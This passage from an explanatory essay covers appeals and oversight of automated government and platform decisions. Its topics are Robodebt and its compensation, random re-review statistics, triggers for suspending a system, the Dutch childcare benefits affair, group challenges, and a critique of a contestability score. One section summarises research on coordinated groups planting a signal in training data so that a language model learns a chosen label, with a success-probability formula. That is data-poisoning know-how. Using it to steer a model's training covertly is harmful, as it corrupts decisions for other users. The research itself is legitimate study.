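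The department also had no system for learning from the decisions. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have recorded why the department lost each case.

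IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) attributes the end of the Robodebt scheme to a threatened class action and a Federal Court ruling. Lawyers filed the class action on 19 November 2019. Eight days later, in a separate case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was invalid. By then it had stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone, and it ended the scheme in June 2020.

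The government refunded about A$746 million and in 2021 settled the class action for A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. The royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported allegations that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. Two class members challenged the settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus costs. The Federal Court approved the agreement in June 2026.

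Most people who paid false debts can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss, and people with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and start the individual ones in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives a total of A$2.4 billion for repayments and compensation, but that seems to include about A$1 billion in cancelled debts that people had never paid.

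Only people who registered can receive the new compensation, so, like an appeal, it misses those who don't come forward. About 116,000 people have registered, at most 27% of those with unlawful debts. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, since the 2021 settlement had not required it.

### What appeals miss

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 10,000 claims. Two hundred people appeal, and reviewers reverse 150 of the refusals. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, is 75%. If the appealed cases were typical of all refusals, 7,500 refusals would be wrong, but if everyone with a good case had appealed, only 150 would be wrong.

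Neither assumption is safe, because people decide for themselves whether to appeal. They are more likely to appeal if they can see the mistake, or if they have time, confidence and someone to help them. The overturn rate also depends on the reviewers. In Arkansas, very few people won appeals over home care while nobody at the hearings could check the software's calculation.

The agency can get a better estimate from random re-review, a fresh examination of a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. Suppose it re-examines 500 of the 9,800 refusals that nobody appealed and finds 60 wrong, or 12%. Then:

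- Wrong refusals without an appeal: 12% × 9,800 = 1,176
- All wrong refusals: 1,176 + 150 = 1,326
- Share that appeals caught: 150/1,326 = 11%

With a sample of 500, the error rate among unappealed refusals could plausibly be between 9.4% and 15.1%. The total number of wrong refusals would then be between about 1,080 and 1,630, and appeals would have caught only 9% to 14% of them.

Appeals can also mislead the agency about what to repair. Suppose some mistakes come from an out-of-date address or income that claimants can see on file, and the rest happen because the software gives a claimant's disability the wrong code, which the claimant can't see.

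| Cause | Reversed on appeal | Found in the 500 re-reviews | Estimated total | Share caught by appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date record | 120 | 15 | 414 | 29% |
| Disability coded wrongly | 30 | 45 | 912 | 3% |
| Both | 150 | 60 | 1,326 | 11% |

The coding fault caused more than twice as many mistakes as old records did, but from the appeals alone, the agency would conclude that old records caused four times as many as the coding fault. Retraining a model on successful appeals would introduce the same bias.

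Random re-review has limits too. If a fault affects ten of the 9,800 people, a sample of 500 has about a 59% chance of including none of them, but one determined appellant could expose it. The estimated error rate also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose they notice only 40% of wrong decisions and mark 4% of correct ones as wrong, like the reviewer in the earlier example. If they report an error rate of 12%, the true rate is (12 − 4)/(40 − 4), or about 22%. The agency should therefore give re-reviewers enough time, hide the original decision from them and have them contact the claimant, since the file may be wrong.

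A re-review can show whether the agency applied its own rules correctly, but not whether a borrower whom a bank refused would have repaid. The bank sees repayment only on loans it makes, which is known as the selective labels problem. Both institutions should also sample approvals, or they will learn about mistakes only in refusals.

### From one reversal to a general repair

Lawfare points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover an error that affects many people. Rosa lost her benefit because the agency matched her with another woman's payroll record. After restoring her payments, it should take five more steps:

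1. **Record the cause.** "Appeal allowed" is too vague. The entry should state that the software matched a payroll record by name alone.
2. **Search for the same cause.** The agency looks for every payment it stopped after a match by name alone, and finds 400.
3. **Reopen those cases.** In 60 of them the dates of birth differ, so it restores the payments while staff check the details. It does this even if the time for appealing has passed.
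4. **Change the rule or model.** The software must now match dates of birth too. The agency reruns the 400 old cases to see whether the change works and whether it creates new mistakes.
5. **Tell those affected.** The agency writes to the 60 claimants, explains the fault, pays what it owes them and corrects any record it sent to other bodies.

Each step should have a deadline and a named official responsible for it, because the reviewer who reverses a decision rarely controls the software. A missed deadline is a poor reason for an agency to keep the money once it knows that its own fault caused the loss, although some Arkansas officials suggested otherwise.

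The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies learn from tribunal cases. Services Australia now analyses each incoming decision for wider implications. But only Comcare, the workers' compensation body, consistently tracked and reported basic figures such as overturn rates and how long cases took. None of the four gave much attention to the cases they settled before a hearing. At three of them, these made up 74% to 81% of some kinds of case, so the agencies were neglecting most of the evidence in those categories. An agency that settles whenever it expects to lose can also indefinitely avoid a ruling against its method.

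An institution that believes a tribunal has misread the law should appeal and get a binding answer, rather than comply in one case and ignore the reasoning in the rest. Australia's new tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024, can make this selective compliance harder. It must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant, and it can order agencies to attend hearings and report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can also issue decisions that other tribunal members must take into account.

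The reform does not guarantee that departments will follow a ruling. In the same month, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another large set of debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on that interpretation.

### When to suspend a system

An institution should choose its triggers for suspension before launch, because later it will have savings and reputations to protect. It should stop the software from making adverse decisions if:

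- a court, a tribunal or its own lawyers conclude that the method is unlawful, unless a higher ruling supports it
- it finds a fault that is causing serious harm and cannot yet identify everyone affected
- random re-review puts the error rate above a limit it chose in advance
- it cannot reconstruct how it reached its decisions.

A tribunal can be wrong, but pausing while a court settles the question usually only delays the institution, which can collect the debts later if they turn out to be lawful. For Rosa's agency, suspension would mean continuing to pay people, and for a bank it would mean sending applications to loan officers. The agency should also stop collecting debts that the method has already produced. Under these rules, Australia would have suspended Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney gave his first decision.

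A small sample may not show whether the error rate is above the limit. If the limit is 5% and a re-review of 50 decisions finds five wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. An agency whose system stops people's income should suspend it at that point and then check more cases, while a platform that sorts photographs could reasonably check more cases before deciding whether to suspend its system.

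### Challenges by groups

Australian claimants won appeals that the government ignored, but parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair usually lost theirs. From the mid-2000s, the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Reviewers who applied the law as the court then read it would have found few errors, so neither the overturn rate nor a random re-review would have exposed the injustice. The authority also used a risk model to select claims for checking, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that its use of applicants' nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

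Families who had used the same childminding agency helped expose the affair. The authority had stopped their benefits in 2014 because it suspected the agency of fraud. By comparing their cases and sharing a lawyer, the families could show that the authority had treated them as a group without evidence against each family. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the authority had dealt too harshly with 232 of them. Journalists and members of parliament then pursued the case. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since offered recognised victims at least 30,000 euros each.

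An association can also complain on behalf of people who have too little money or security to do so alone. One such complaint, for Uber drivers, led to the 825 million euro fine. CNIL lists two earlier fines that followed the same complaint: 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and 290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. But the latest fine came six years after the complaint, and fines do not go to drivers who lost income.

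Drivers can pool evidence as well. Under the GDPR, each can request his data, and a union or other organisation can combine the results. A single driver's file might show only that the platform closed his account when his rating was 4.3. Files from 500 drivers might show that it closes nearly every account below 4.4, or that it does so more often in one city than another. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the pool may exaggerate how common the problem is, but it can still reveal a rule that no single file would. Muna Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives Uber drivers' requests as an example of how workers use their data rights. It describes a trade union institute's study, which concludes that the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken those rights.

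Some groups try to change what a model learns instead of asking anyone for a new decision. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their model, members of a group agree to change their own data in the same way. For instance, freelancers might put an unusual character in their CVs and all list the same skill, so that the platform's software learns to associate the character with that skill. If α is the group's share of the training data and ξ is how often the signal occurs naturally, an ideal learning algorithm will give the chosen label to someone who uses the signal with a probability of at least

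1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

If 1% of people take part and the signal occurs naturally in one CV in a thousand, the probability is at least 90%. If only 0.1% take part, the guaranteed minimum falls almost to zero. Both figures assume the worst case, in which everyone else with the signal has a different label. In experiments with tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, very small groups could strongly influence a language model, much as the theory predicted.

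This gives workers some bargaining power where a platform accepts no appeals, but it is closer to a strike than to an appeal. Nobody has to judge whether the group's demand is fair, and its members may gain at the expense of other users. The strategy also requires control over the data the model is trained on, which people turned down by a bank do not have.

| | Individual appeal | Group challenge |
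|---|---|---|
| Best for | Facts about one person | A faulty rule, model or practice |
| Speed | Often weeks or months | Often years |
| Who benefits | Usually the person who appeals | Potentially everyone affected |
| Main weakness | The fault may continue | Members' interests may conflict |

Robodebt shows why people need both individual appeals and class actions. An appeal could cancel a debt years before the class action ended, and Carney's decisions identified the legal flaw before any court did. But the government could afford to lose those cases one at a time. The class action put far more money at stake, although its first settlement undervalued the claims because so much evidence was still hidden. Group settlements also divide people into categories. Under the 2026 agreement, people who received a Robodebt letter and then supplied their own income figures get nothing, and five of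 them, or others on their behalf, objected to this.

### Tests of a running system

An institution can use six measures to find out whether its appeals work.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Ask a random sample of refused people whether they know that software was involved and how to appeal | People may know about the right but fear using it |
| Completion | Divide finished appeals by those people started | It leaves out everyone who never started |
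| Time | Measure from the appeal to the corrected payment or record, including the slowest 10% | An average can hide very long waits |
| Reversals by group | Compare overturn rates by disability, language, ethnicity and so on | Equal rates can hide unequal errors |
| Errors missed | Re-review a random sample of unappealed decisions | Reviewers may miss errors too |
| Repeats | Count reversals whose cause the institution had already recorded | Vague records make repeats hard to recognise |

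The agency needs to consider appeal outcomes together with re-reviews of unappealed refusals. Suppose its 10,000 refusals are split equally between two groups. Reviewers reverse 60 of 80 appeals from group A and 90 of 120 from group B, so both groups have an overturn rate of 75%. Re-reviews of 250 unappealed refusals in each group then find 20 mistakes in A and 40 in B. Combining both sources, an estimated 9% of all refusals in group A were wrong, compared with 17% in group B, a difference the agency would have missed if it had compared only the appeals.

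Setting targets for these measures can distort them. Staff can raise the completion rate by discouraging people from starting appeals, and they can shorten the average time by rejecting difficult appeals quickly. The number of repeated problems is harder to reduce without fixing the causes, provided that people outside the appeal team check how staff record those causes.

### A score for contestability

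Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a single score between 0 and 1. An institution rates its system on eight properties, divides each rating by the maximum and adds up the results using these weights:

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 |
| Traceability (the quality of its records) | 0.12 |
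| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 |
| Adaptivity (whether it improves after challenges) | 0.10 |
| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate them | 0.07 |

The questionnaire behind the score is a useful checklist. Its questions under ease of contestation, for example, include whether appeals are free, whether people receive updates and whether they can see how often past appeals succeeded.

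The total is much less useful, because a system can score well without letting affected people challenge anything. A fully explainable system with good records, safeguards, audits and explanations would score 0.71 even if it accepted no appeals. One of the paper's three illustrative cases, a hospital system that reads chest X-rays, scores 0.551 although patients cannot appeal. An automated lending system whose applicants can appeal scores only 0.44.

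Part of that gap comes from an arithmetic error. The figures listed for the lending system add up to 0.513, and those for the third case, a news recommender, add up to 0.376, not the 0.32 given. The lending system also gets only one of two points for openness, although a system earns both under the questionnaire when end users can contest its decisions. With the second point, it would score 0.573 and rank above the hospital, so the order of the two depends on a single judgement.

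The safeguards rating is even cruder because it has only two values, so the hospital gets full marks for safeguards that the paper describes as minimal. The paper also defines safeguards in two ways, as protection from harm or retaliation during a challenge and as protection from harmful decisions. The lending system also gets full marks, even though it does not promise to protect applicants from harm or retaliation if they appeal.

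Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and may not suit every field. They chose the weights themselves and demonstrate the score on brief descriptions of three systems. They do not report whether different assessors give the same system similar scores, or whether systems with higher scores correct more of their mistakes. Their formal definition of contestability includes an outcome, the success rate of the group that succeeds least often, but the score does not. In 2026 Freiesleben and colleagues still thought researchers had neglected the subject partly because it lacked clear definitions and a systematic way to apply them.

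To validate the score, researchers could have two teams independently rate 30 systems in use, then measure what share of its wrong decisions each system corrects. If systems that score 0.8 correct no larger a share than those that score 0.4, the weights need to change. Until someone has done this, institutions can use the questionnaire to find missing features, but should judge their appeals by the errors those appeals correct and miss.
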